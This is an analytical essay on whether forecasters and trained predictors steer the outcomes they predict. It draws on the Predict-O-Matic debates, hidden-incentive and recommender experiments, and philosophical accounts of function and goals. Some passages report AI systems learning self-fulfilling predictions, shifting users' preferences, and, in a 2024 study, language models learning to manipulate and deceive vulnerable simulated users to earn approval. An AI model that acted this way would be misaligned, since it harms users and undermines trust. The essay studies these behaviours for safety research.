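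That last point is less reassuring for forecasters, which can be very simple. Suppose a power surge scrambles another computer's memory and by chance leaves it holding an exact duplicate of the selected forecaster, including a stored forecast of 1 and records of trials it never ran. The duplicate passes the reversal test, since it would move to 0.5 if readers reversed their response. We can predict what it will do next year without knowing about the surge. But the surge is the only true explanation of why it publishes 1 this year, and that explanation doesn't involve any effect on readers. The difference doesn't last long. Once the duplicate has tested some other forecasts and returned to 1 because 1 scored better, its own trials explain why it publishes 1.

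### The full fair or the good score

The selected forecaster keeps predicting 1 because that prediction scores well, and the crowd is only the means to that score. A sceptic could therefore say that the prediction's purpose is the good score alone, and that the crowd is not part of that purpose.

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system values something for its own sake by removing that thing's effect on the outcome and checking whether the system still adapts. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. We can apply the same test to the selected forecaster by calculating its scores from an old list of results. Changes in how readers respond then make no difference to which forecast it keeps. Sell-outs therefore affect the program's choice only through its score.

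But an effect can be a means to something else and still be a function. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, even though pumping explains why there are hearts only because it helped animals survive and reproduce. In the same way, the 1 is there because it draws a crowd, and drawing a crowd mattered because it improved the score.

The purpose of a forecast can differ from the goal of the program that makes it. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) reports that Wright made a similar distinction. A chair has a function but no goals, because it can't act. On the selection account, the forecast of 1 can have the function of drawing a crowd, while the program's goal, if it has any, is a low error. The organisers were therefore right about what the 1 was for, but wrong to expect the program to keep publishing it after a forecast of 0 began to score better.

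At that fair, filling the field was the way to make attendance predictable, so the history of the 1 supports "it is there because it fills the fair" and "it is there because it makes the fair predictable" equally well. More detail about the trials would not settle which description gives its purpose.

### Systems that keep themselves going

The organisational account looks for a system's purposes in what it does to maintain itself, regardless of its ancestry. Barandiaran and Rama explain the heart's function this way in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them, so it is failing if it doesn't pump as they require. The same reasoning gives standards for how much a part should do at a given moment. For instance, someone who has been holding her breath needs to breathe faster for a while. Rocks,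 tables and cars don't maintain themselves like this, so they have no purposes of their own.

The forecasters don't maintain themselves by making predictions. Publishing a forecast of 1 doesn't repair the computer or pay for its electricity. If the town decided to switch off any program with a poor score, a good forecast would help keep the program running. But the town would be doing the maintenance, just as an owner does when he keeps a car because it starts every morning.

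The closest thing to self-maintenance in the selected forecaster is the stored 1, which produces the scores that keep it stored. Barandiaran and Rama describe such self-reinforcing habits and compare them to a riverbed that channels water and deepens as the water flows. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, because only a web of habits that depend on each other has an identity to preserve. On this view, the stored 1 does not have one, because it is a single number.

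On this account, therefore, nothing is at stake for the program when a forecast goes wrong, though the 1 can still be there because of its effect on readers. Babcock argues that neither this account nor a broader version of the selection account keeps purposes out of non-living nature, and that we should accept that minerals can have purposes to some degree. That conclusion is more awkward for an account that ties purposes to self-maintenance than for one on which a program's stored number already has them.

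The two accounts also differ on Millikan's accidental double. On the organisational account, its heart has a function from the first beat because the rest of its body depends on the pumping. The duplicate forecaster's first 1 has no purpose on either account. On the selection account, this is because the number has no history of selection, and on the organisational account, it is because the program does nothing to keep itself going.

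## Do trained predictors learn to use their influence?

The selected forecaster exploits its readers because its rule compares scores after publication. Engineers rarely write such a rule by hand. They train a predictor to be accurate and accept whatever behaviour results, which might include pushing events towards the forecast. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this possibility in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a company whose machine answers questions about everything and learns only to make accurate predictions.

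In Demski's story, a company's staff argue about what their prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if published, so something has to determine which one the machine gives. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, and doesn't search for the output that earns the most reward. Demski doesn't endorse any character's view, and the characters are partly talking about different mechanisms.

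The intern worries about how a program chooses between accurate predictions, such as the forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the bank-run example. A program that compared scores would never keep 0.6, because that forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for the other two. But refitting also moves a program away from 0.6, so if it ends up at 0.9, we can't tell from that alone whether scores played any part.

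A different worry is that the machine's predictions change the outcomes later used to grade it. Training might therefore favour predictions whose effects improve the machine's score, even if nothing in the machine represents those effects. Or the machine might work out how people would react to each possible answer and give one that would still be correct after they reacted. Only this last mechanism requires awareness of influence, and it started the longest argument.

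### Would the machine model itself?

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a machine trained to predict probably wouldn't treat itself as special. If a machine that makes predictions appears in its data, it will look for patterns in that machine's behaviour as it would for anything else. His example of the alternative is a stock analyst who expects Acme's shares to still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for something to write that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell thinks ordinary prediction doesn't include this search. He adds that a machine can't use its own answer as evidence while still working that answer out.

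Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. If the data force a model to represent itself, it will contain information about its own predictions twice, once in the mechanism that makes them and once in its representation of the world. Using the same mechanism for both would be simpler. Maxwell compared this to expecting a compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that a language model such as GPT-2 learns almost all of its prediction mechanism in training, so the duplication would be inside the model.

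Hubinger's argument applies only if representing itself helps the machine predict its data. Self-representation doesn't help a machine that makes forecasts for a fair and whose only data is ticket sales. Shared machinery would also let the machine predict its next answer well, but it would not make the machine prefer one answer to another.

Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of what could go wrong with a machine like his, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the machine needs only a crude description of itself. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully they protect the records, which depends on the machine's answer. Suppose the machine describes itself as "a box that gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips". A low probability would make the person neglect the files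 and buy more paper, and hence more paperclips. So the machine calculates the lowest self-fulfilling probability and reports it, which makes both the prediction and the machine's description of itself accurate.

Further training for accuracy wouldn't correct this description, because its predictions keep coming true. But training for accuracy doesn't explain why the description mentions paperclips. So the example shows how a machine could keep pushing towards an arbitrary result, but it doesn't show that training tends to create such a machine.

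In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a machine could reach self-fulfilling predictions without recognising itself, for example by believing that some forecaster, possibly another machine, is always right. Suppose the fair program has a model of the town's readers and assumes that "the published forecast" always comes true, without identifying that forecast as its own. Starting from any draft, it makes the same corrections as the refitted forecaster until it reaches 0.5, but all in one morning's calculation.

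Repeated questions could have the same effect. If operators keep asking about the same event, and each answer is included in the data for the next, the answers may settle on one that reflects the effect of its own publication. Maxwell suggests asking instead what would happen if people ignored both the answer and those of any other highly trusted forecaster.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a similar test for language models. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. They would repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer, and check whether it predicts simpler experiments in the first case. Such a difference would not necessarily show steering, since people who let a machine choose their experiments might really run simpler ones.

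### What the training signal leaves out

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, noticed that he and Maxwell had been imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed collection of past situations and outcomes. If the collection records that the fair sold out in 2015, no answer the program gives during training can change that, so training doesn't reward influence. The collection may contain the effects of older forecasts, and the program can learn those patterns like any others. After its release, the program will still influence people, perhaps always in the same direction, but not because influence improved its score during training.

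Finnveden was imagining a program that makes a prediction, waits for the outcome and then learns from its error. The error now includes the effect of the prediction, but the program may still not learn to use that effect. It depends on how the training makes its adjustments. For squared error, a small increase in the published forecast p changes the expected error at the rate:

2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p)

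Here R′(p) is the slope of the response function. The first term corresponds to learning and the second to steering, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. Most predictors learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor slightly in the direction that would have reduced its error on the observed outcomes. This method holds those outcomes fixed, so it uses only the first term.

Suppose the fair program publishes 0.6. The first term is 0.08, so gradient descent, which uses only that term, lowers the forecast until it returns to 0.5. The second term is −0.12, which makes the total −0.04, so a method that used both terms would reduce the error by raising the forecast, up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated gradient descent of this kind settles at an accurate forecast.

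Training by trial and error can reward a predictor for influencing the outcomes it predicts. Finnveden described an algorithm that makes random changes and keeps those that work, and he expected it to end up searching for self-fulfilling predictions. Reinforcement learning works in roughly the same way, varying a system's outputs and strengthening those that earn more reward. Engineers could also introduce trial and error without noticing. If they release two versions of a predictor and keep the one with the better live score, they are selecting partly for influence, even if each version learned only from archived data.

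Predictions can also drift in one direction without anything comparing scores. Demski gave the example of someone who often asks a machine to predict what he will do, and who tends to do what it says. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Demski thought the person and the machine together were optimising for predictions that come true, although the learning algorithm was not searching for such predictions.

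Vanessa Kosoy offered a simple model of how a predictor can drift towards one answer. In each round, a machine predicts one of two outcomes, A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often B occurs, as if its predictions had no effect, and predicts B that often. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate rises. Kosoy sketched a proof that the machine ends up always predicting B.

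The drift could be extremely slow. If the machine weights all past rounds equally, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the average share in which it names A to halve. If it uses only the latest large batch of rounds, the share halves after about 69 batches.

This drift differs from choosing the prediction with the better score. Suppose naming A worked 99% of the time and naming B only 98%. A machine that compared scores would always name A. Kosoy's machine would settle at naming A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and would be wrong slightly more often. It keeps influencing events in a regular direction, but not because doing so makes it more accurate.

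### Experiments with a hidden incentive

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found, like Oesterheld and colleagues, that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. This does not show whether a program would learn to manipulate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learners act on an incentive to change their own future data. They call the incentive "revealed" if a learner with unlimited training would come to act on it more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not.

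In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. Programs that learned by gradient descent almost never used this influence.

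Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as how quickly they learn. Large populations often learned to make the false prediction, even though the measure of error was the same as before.

Their second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

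| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so a program that learns only from immediate reward should defect. But always defecting earns −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Ordinary learners defected. Large populations of learners often learned to cooperate, as did learners trained with a different outer procedure that adjusted them to increase their total reward over several rounds.

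Even a Q-learning program with no outer procedure sometimes cooperated. Q-learning estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it often cooperated twice in a row, and the first cooperation raised the reward for the second. The program credited that higher reward to the second move, although the first had caused it.

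To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a learner's action went to whichever learner arrived next. This "context swapping" cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This is good evidence that selection caused the steering, since most of the behaviour disappeared when learners stopped benefiting from its effects.

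Context swapping would not help with the fair, because a forecast of 1 affects the same fair used to score it. The forecaster would benefit before moving to another town, and the method works only on influence whose benefit comes later.

The last experiment simulated a news site. A small neural network chose which type of article to put at the top of the page, and earned credit for predicting what each visitor would click. Seeing a topic there increased visitors' interest in it, and visitors who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Predictions became accurate sooner with population-based training, and visitors' interests and the mix of visitors both changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

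The simulation included these effects by design, so audiences changed under ordinary training too. The comparison between recommenders with the same accuracy is stronger evidence. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well on the news site, so there is no matching evidence that the extra change depended on the benefit it brought.

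### Recommenders that shift preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave recommenders an incentive to change the tastes of simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees, but users chose most consistently when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender could get more engagement from consistent users by moving their tastes towards one of those points.

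One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. A third also learned to maximise engagement over the series, but with a penalty for recommendations that would have suited users poorly if their tastes had stayed the same or had developed under random recommendations. The table shows average totals in the simulation's units, where higher is better.

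| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by original tastes | Value judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced 31% more engagement, but judged by users' initial tastes, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The long-term recommender gathered users around one point on the circle, while under random recommendations they drifted towards the opposite point and clustered less tightly.

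The recommender that maximised immediate engagement moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, but less, so some of the push arose without any reward for its later effects. The long-term recommender's extra push is better evidence of selection, because only that recommender was rewarded for engagement that came after tastes had changed. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would act on this incentive, and warned that recommenders in real settings might not. The simulated users also contributed to the change by adopting tastes that suited the content they expected to see.

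The learners in these experiments from 2020 and 2022 were very simple. The program in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. Later work on language models found more elaborate behaviour, but with a different reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

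This targeting is strong evidence that training selected for manipulation, since it appeared where it earned approval. If it were just a side effect of how the models wrote, the other 98% of users should have encountered it too. But a model can earn approval by flattering someone without predicting anything, so the experiment doesn't show that training for accuracy would have a similar result. The users were also simulated, so it is unclear how often real people would reward such behaviour.

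### Are real users becoming more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the study of simulated tastes, has argued that recommenders make their users more predictable. This is true only if recommendations change people in ways that make them easier to predict. It counts as steering by selection only if the system also makes those recommendations because they have that effect.

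There is good evidence that recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which changing what people saw online affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants listened to songs with recommendations from three systems that were 80%, 50% and 20% accurate, and rated each song from 1 to 9. The recommendations influenced their ratings of songs they already liked or disliked. A cue that they would dislike a song had a larger effect when they trusted the system more. Such cues are therefore partly self-fulfilling, and more so when the system is known to be accurate. The experiment did not test whether a recommender would learn to choose cues for this effect.

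Evidence that people become more predictable is much weaker. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable, manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. A later simulation, *SimUSER* (2025), used 50 language-model agents as film viewers and a recommender that offered only action and horror. The agents came to rate those genres more highly, especially after 20 pages of recommendations, and generally gave lower ratings to very different genres. The simulation shows influence but not a recommender learning to use it, because the recommender followed a fixed rule and gained nothing from the change. It also doesn't show how people would react, since the agents may be reproducing what they learned about repeated exposure from their training texts.

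A platform's rising accuracy wouldn't prove Russell's claim either. Suppose a site has 100 visitors and predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half of them and 60% for the other half, or 75% overall. If 40 of the less predictable visitors leave, accuracy rises to 85% even though nobody's interests have changed. Krueger and colleagues designed their news site so that visitors' interests could change and visitors could also leave.

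Audits with automated accounts can help test part of the claim by showing what a platform offers to an account that behaves in a certain way, such as one that watches every horror trailer. But an account that follows a fixed script has no tastes to change, so it can't become more predictable. An experiment with real people could measure changes in predictability directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to personalised or unpersonalised feeds for several months, then offer everyone the same random mixture of items. If personalised feeds had made people more predictable, a model trained equally on both groups should predict the personalised group's choices more accurately. The researchers would have to keep track of everyone who left, or the comparison could repeat the mistake of the site with 100 visitors.

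Even a clear increase in users' predictability would show only that a recommender had influenced them, not that it was selecting recommendations for this effect. A recommender that only matched past clicks could narrow people's tastes by repeatedly offering what they had already chosen. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the training as well as the feed. They could train one version on rewards that include its later effects on users and another on rewards that exclude them, then compare how much each changes people's preferences. This comparison is important because some platforms already use the relevant kind of training. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and others have trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with significant gains in performance. Researchers can't tell from a gain in engagement alone how much of it came from finding what people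 liked and how much from changing it.

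## Is the goal in the system or in our description of it?

People who study a platform from outside can seldom inspect its training, and often have only its behaviour to go on. That is enough to apply the interpretive account, on which a system has a goal if treating it as though it had one is a good way to predict its behaviour. The worry is that such a goal belongs to our description and not to the system. Philosophers raised this worry about plants and animals long before anyone raised it about software.

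### Kant and the blade of grass

In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790), Kant argues that nobody can establish that living things could have come only from a cause that acts on intentions. He thinks we can claim only that human beings can't make sense of living things without thinking of them as if such a cause had produced them. He writes that we add purposes to nature in our thought, as a guide to studying it, rather than observing them there. He calls such a guide "regulative" because it directs our study of a thing without describing the thing.

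A tree shows why the comparison with design seemed unavoidable to him. The leaves depend on the trunk and the trunk depends on the leaves, so each part is there partly because of the whole. Mechanical explanation instead explains the whole by its parts. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *design and autonomy* explains, our only model for a whole that determines its own parts is a designer, who has an idea of the whole before making the parts. Yet a tree differs from a designed object such as a watch in that its parts produce and maintain one another.

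Kant thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain a blade of grass by natural laws alone, without appeal to intention. He also thought it presumptuous to deny that nature contained a mechanism that worked this way. Natural selection has since provided roughly the kind of explanation he ruled out, at least for how a species came by its features, so comparing organisms to designed things now looks less necessary than he believed.

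The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* entry points out that if we regard a tree as like an artefact without believing it is one, we still have to explain in what respect we regard it that way. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg suggests that we hold it to standards, as when we say that a heart ought to pump, without supposing that anyone designed it to meet them.

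Kant's reason for talking of purposes was that we can't understand some things in any other way. That reason doesn't apply to the selected forecaster, because an engineer can read its program line by line. If it still makes sense to treat the program as aiming at low error, it must be for a different reason.

### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we attribute goals to things because doing so helps us predict them. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called anything we can explain or predict this last way an "intentional system" (Ward, 2025, *Towards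 a Theory of AI Personhood*). On this view, having a goal means being an intentional system.

Only some systems are usefully described as having goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take up Dennett's example of a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. For a program that plays the board game go, a full mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and gives an opponent useful information.

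Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* that such goals are not mere fictions. The go program gives some support to his view, because choosing to describe it as wanting to win doesn't determine whether that description works. An opponent who assumed that the program wanted to lose would make bad predictions, and so would someone who assumed that the thrown stone wanted to reach the ground by the shortest route.

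A common objection is that thermostats pass the test. They do, but only barely. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting", so describing the thermostat in terms of a goal gains us almost nothing. This reply works if having a goal is a matter of degree, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that a thermostat has no goals at all and a person certainly does.

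### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the test into a calculation. They define a device as a system we describe by a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. They define an agent as a system we describe by what it is trying to maximise, on the assumption that it usually picks one of the best actions available. Let A be the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, gave to the behaviour we observed, and let D be the same for the device descriptions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

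P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device chooses each move from its last move and what is in the cell ahead, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. They favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, so a system can move inefficiently and still look like an agent.

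In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The comparison strongly favoured the agent hypothesis if agents could change their goals, and strongly favoured the alternative if they couldn't. The path was the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which kinds of agent the researchers had thought to include.

The same method can compare two explanations of the fair program, here with invented probabilities. Suppose the program can publish one of eleven forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The device hypothesis is that it copies the observed frequency of sell-outs, 0.5. This hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to a forecast of 0.5 and 0.01 to each of the others. The agent hypothesis is that the program publishes whichever forecast scores best. It gives 0.9 to that forecast, split equally where two tie, and shares the remaining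 0.1 among the rest. We see the program publish 1 under the original response and 0.5 after readers reverse their response.

| What the program publishes | Probability if it is an agent | Probability if it is a device |
|---|---|---|
| 1, under the original response | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, under the reversed response | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.405 | 0.009 |

The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by 45 to 1, which makes it about 98% likely if we began with even odds. The forecast of 0.5 did not affect these odds, because both hypotheses predicted it equally well. That forecast does matter if we also consider the faulty printing plate. If the plate hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to a forecast of 1 every time, and 0.01 to anything else, the odds would favour it over the agent hypothesis by 2 to 1 after the first report, but favour the agent hypothesis by 45 to 1 after both.

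A device with a more detailed rule does better than either. Suppose its rule is "publish 1 if high forecasts attract readers and 0.5 if they repel them", and each number has a probability of 0.9. The joint probability is then 0.81, twice that of the agent hypothesis, which did not predict whether the program would choose 0 or 1. Orseau and colleagues propose giving longer descriptions less initial weight, halving it for each extra binary digit, so one extra digit would cancel the device's lead here. Each new way for readers to respond would also require another entry in the device's rule, while the rule "publish whatever scores best" would stay the same length.

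### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on a goal with blind guessing instead of with predictions based on a rival device. They define a choice as goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) to the extent that we can predict the choice well by supposing that it optimises the function.

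To avoid assuming that only perfect performers have goals, they consider every average level of success that the system could achieve. For each level they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then pick whichever of these models, m, best predicts what the system really does. With n options to choose from, the measure for a single choice is:

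goal-directedness = average of [ln m(choice) − ln(1/n)]

If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the model's predictions is −0.50. Blind guessing gives −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum, 0.69, and one that moved at random would get zero.

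The measure is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. Oddly, this means that the search by the man groping in a dark room for matches that aren't there counts as no more directed at matches than sitting still would be, because nothing he does changes whether he finds them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a similar case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, with a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none.

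MacDermott and colleagues say their measure captures how likely it is that a system's performance is an accident. The fair shows that a definition of steering needs something different. With the eleven forecasts under the original response, and a low expected error as the goal, the selected forecaster's steady 1 gets ln 11 − ln 2, or 1.70, because the goal doesn't determine whether the program will choose 0 or 1. The refitted forecaster's steady 0.5 gets ln 11, or 2.40, the highest possible value. This is because 0.5 has the highest expected error of the eleven forecasts, so we could predict it perfectly by supposing that the program wanted to do as badly as possible.

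MacDermott and colleagues know that their measure gives perfect avoidance the same score as perfect pursuit, and they suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than random. With that sign, the refitted forecaster gets −2.40. But when readers reverse their response, 0.5 becomes the best forecast and the same program gets +2.40, although it has published 0.5 throughout and has never compared two scores. Random choice would be unlikely to match that performance, so in one sense it is not an accident, but in another sense it is, because the program would publish 0.5 whether that number scored well or badly.

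The result also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the faulty plate is maximally goal-directed towards printing a 1. We also can't always use the measure to distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its measured goal-directedness towards the nearer outcome must be at least as high.

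### Does it depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that whether a system has agency depends on a "reference frame". They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which requires four things: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and these four choices together make up the reference frame.

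The choice matters most for goals. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle about which goals are meaningful, and Dennett's criterion of usefulness is one candidate. We also have to decide what counts as adaptation. The refitted forecaster changes its number from year to year, but always by the same rule.

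Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't support so strong a claim. They offer no formal proof, and an answer can depend on which choice we make and still be a matter of fact once we have made it. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are facts about him. Similarly, nothing inside the boundary adapts to readers if we draw it around the selected forecaster's stored number, but something does if we include the trials.

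### When behaviour misleads

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the whole approach. They argue that inferring agency only from outward behaviour makes behaviour the de facto mark of agency, so a system that imitates an agent will pass for one even if its inner workings are entirely different. This is the most serious objection to the interpretive account. Orseau and colleagues' own test shows how an imitation can pass for an agent. Their simulator let the experimenter dictate the triangle's moves, so a path that favoured the agent hypothesis by 940 to 1 need not have come from any goal inside the triangle.

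A defender of the account can answer that a short record of behaviour misleads because it is short. Kagan and colleagues themselves give the example of an excellent poker player who loses through bad luck but would probably have won with other cards. What the player would do with other cards is still behaviour. If we move the balloon and the dictated triangle carries on to the old spot, the agent hypothesis fails. If the experimenter notices and redirects the triangle, the triangle and the experimenter together have a goal, and we drew the system's boundary in the wrong place. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that watching how a system responds to such changes might separate true goals from spurious ones.

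Examining a system's internal workings also requires interpretation. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent must at least be able to change, through its own activity, how it transforms information. They place systems that only react, and systems that use memory in a fixed way, in lower classes. Whether the selected forecaster meets this condition depends on whether we regard its stored forecast as part of how it transforms information or only as a memory that a fixed rule updates. Their own examples show the difficulty, because they put a classical on/off thermostat in the lowest class and a "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches between on and off, in the class above.

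Goals may also be hard to find inside a system because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the tasks were artificial and a better method might have succeeded, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede.

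The interpretive account has to give the same goals to any two systems that behave identically under every change anyone could make, even if one works out the best action and the other looks it up in an enormous table. Whether that is a mistake depends on what we want to know when we ask about goals.

### A different question from what the forecast is for

If we want to know what the system will do, we can use the interpretive account to choose between two possible goals, filling the fair and making it predictable. We could not choose between them using the selected forecaster's history. The two goals lead to different predictions once a forecast of 0 scores better, because only a program that aimed at predictability would switch to that forecast.

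But the interpretive account replaces the question of what a system is for with the question of how best to predict it. On this account, an accidental duplicate of the selected forecaster has the same goal as the original from its first day. The forecast that the town locked at 1 no longer has a goal, because the best way to predict it is to expect a 1 whatever readers do. A fire officer planning for next year's crowd can rely on that prediction, but a reporter who asks why the town has been announcing sell-outs as certain for ten years needs to hear about the trials.

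## Does steering require an intention?

Suppose an organiser had overridden the program in all ten of those years. The answer to the reporter's question would then simply be that he wanted a crowd and announced sell-outs to get one. On the intentional account, only this kind of case counts as steering, because somebody must intend the fair to fill. Philosophers of action have said little about published forecasts, but they have argued at length about what distinguishes something a person does from something that merely happens. Their answers bear on whether an unaware forecaster can steer anything.

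### Three ways to spill coffee

In "Agency", a 1971 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes three ways a man might spill his coffee. He might do it on purpose, he might do it while meaning to spill tea, mistakenly thinking that his cup holds tea, or somebody might jiggle his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but he isn't the agent when somebody jiggles his hand. The man who meant to spill tea is the agent, even though he didn't spill the coffee intentionally, because he intentionally spilled what was in his cup, and that was the same event as spilling the coffee.

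Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. Hamlet doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, but he is the agent of that killing because the same act was intentional under another description, killing the man behind the arras. Anscombe also explained action in terms of intentional action, but unlike Davidson, she denied that the link between an intention and an action is causal.

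Mistakes can be actions too. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a person who misreads one is still reading it intentionally. Similarly, the typesetter who printed 0.9 instead of 0.1 intentionally set a number, so if his misprint filled the fair, filling the fair was something he did. The program that had calculated 0.1 did nothing in this sense, because nothing that happens in it is intentional under any description.

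The program doesn't intend even to calculate, so on Davidson's view it is not the agent of anything its forecast brings about. Its ignorance of its readers would not by itself prevent it from being one. Davidson thinks that a man who moves his finger also moves the air molecules around it, even if he has never heard of molecules. Likewise, a clerk who worked out the forecast by hand, with no idea that anyone would read it, would be the agent who drew whatever crowd came because of it. He only has to know what he is doing under some description, such as "working out this sum".

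Someone can be the agent of an outcome without steering towards it. The typesetter filled the fair by mistake, and a different mistake might have emptied it. So the intentional account of steering must go beyond Davidson's criterion and require that the agent intend the outcome itself.

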